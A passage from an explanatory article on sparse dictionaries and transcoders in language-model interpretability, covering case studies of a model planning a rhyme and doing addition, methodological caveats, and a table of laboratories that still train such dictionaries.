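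fᵢ (eⱼ · dᵢ)

If fᵢ is 3 and the dot product is 0.5, feature i adds 1.5 to the input of feature j. Attention and any layers in between can add indirect contributions, but this direct contribution can be calculated without an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues had used ordinary autoencoders to look for such links in the weights and found no meaningful ones.

In 2025, Anthropic applied transcoder-like dictionaries to its own models. Peng and colleagues count the results as discoveries of unknown concepts. In one case, the model was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, one feature was active for words that rhyme with "it" and another for "rabbit", the word that would end that line. The model had apparently chosen its rhyme in advance, and the Anthropic researchers confirmed this by changing the features. In another case, they asked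 the model to add 36 and 59. One feature represented a sum ending in 5 and another a sum of roughly 40 and 50, and together they gave 95.

Few people would have guessed either method beforehand, so researchers would have been unlikely to test for it with a probe. The interventions also make these studies better evidence than a list of active features. But each study covers one kind of prompt, and a good explanation that uses transcoder features doesn't prove that those features were necessary. Lamsiyah and colleagues ask that such studies also test alternative pathways and show what the dictionary adds over other units, such as the neurons that Arora and colleagues used for circuit tracing in 2026.

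### Who still trains dictionaries

The negative results of early 2025 changed laboratories' goals for these tools more than they reduced the number of people using them. The table gives recent published examples from each of the main organizations. None of this work aims to produce the complete list of features that motivated research in 2022.

| Organization | Published work | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
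| Anthropic | Transcoder-like dictionaries for its own models, 2025 | Tracing how a model arrives at an answer |
| OpenAI | 2.1 million features for GPT-4o, June 2025 | Finding what fine-tuning changed |
| Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its open suite | Giving outside safety researchers tools to study Gemma models |
| Goodfire | A dictionary for Kimi K2 Thinking, February 2026 | Changing a large open model's reasoning as it runs |

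Google DeepMind still appears in the table after its announcement. Smith and colleagues had said they would keep autoencoders as one of their tools, and the new suite uses Matryoshka training, which they had singled out as promising. OpenAI has also worked on weight-sparse models, which are meant to avoid the need for a dictionary.

The open dictionaries have enabled research by groups outside the laboratories that could not afford to train their own. Jørgensen and Hansen can run their experiment for most of the forums within 24 hours on one machine because Gemma Scope was already available. Such groups now also use learned features for work that has little to do with safety. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues includes a system that removes language-identity features from text embeddings so that a search in one language can find documents in another.
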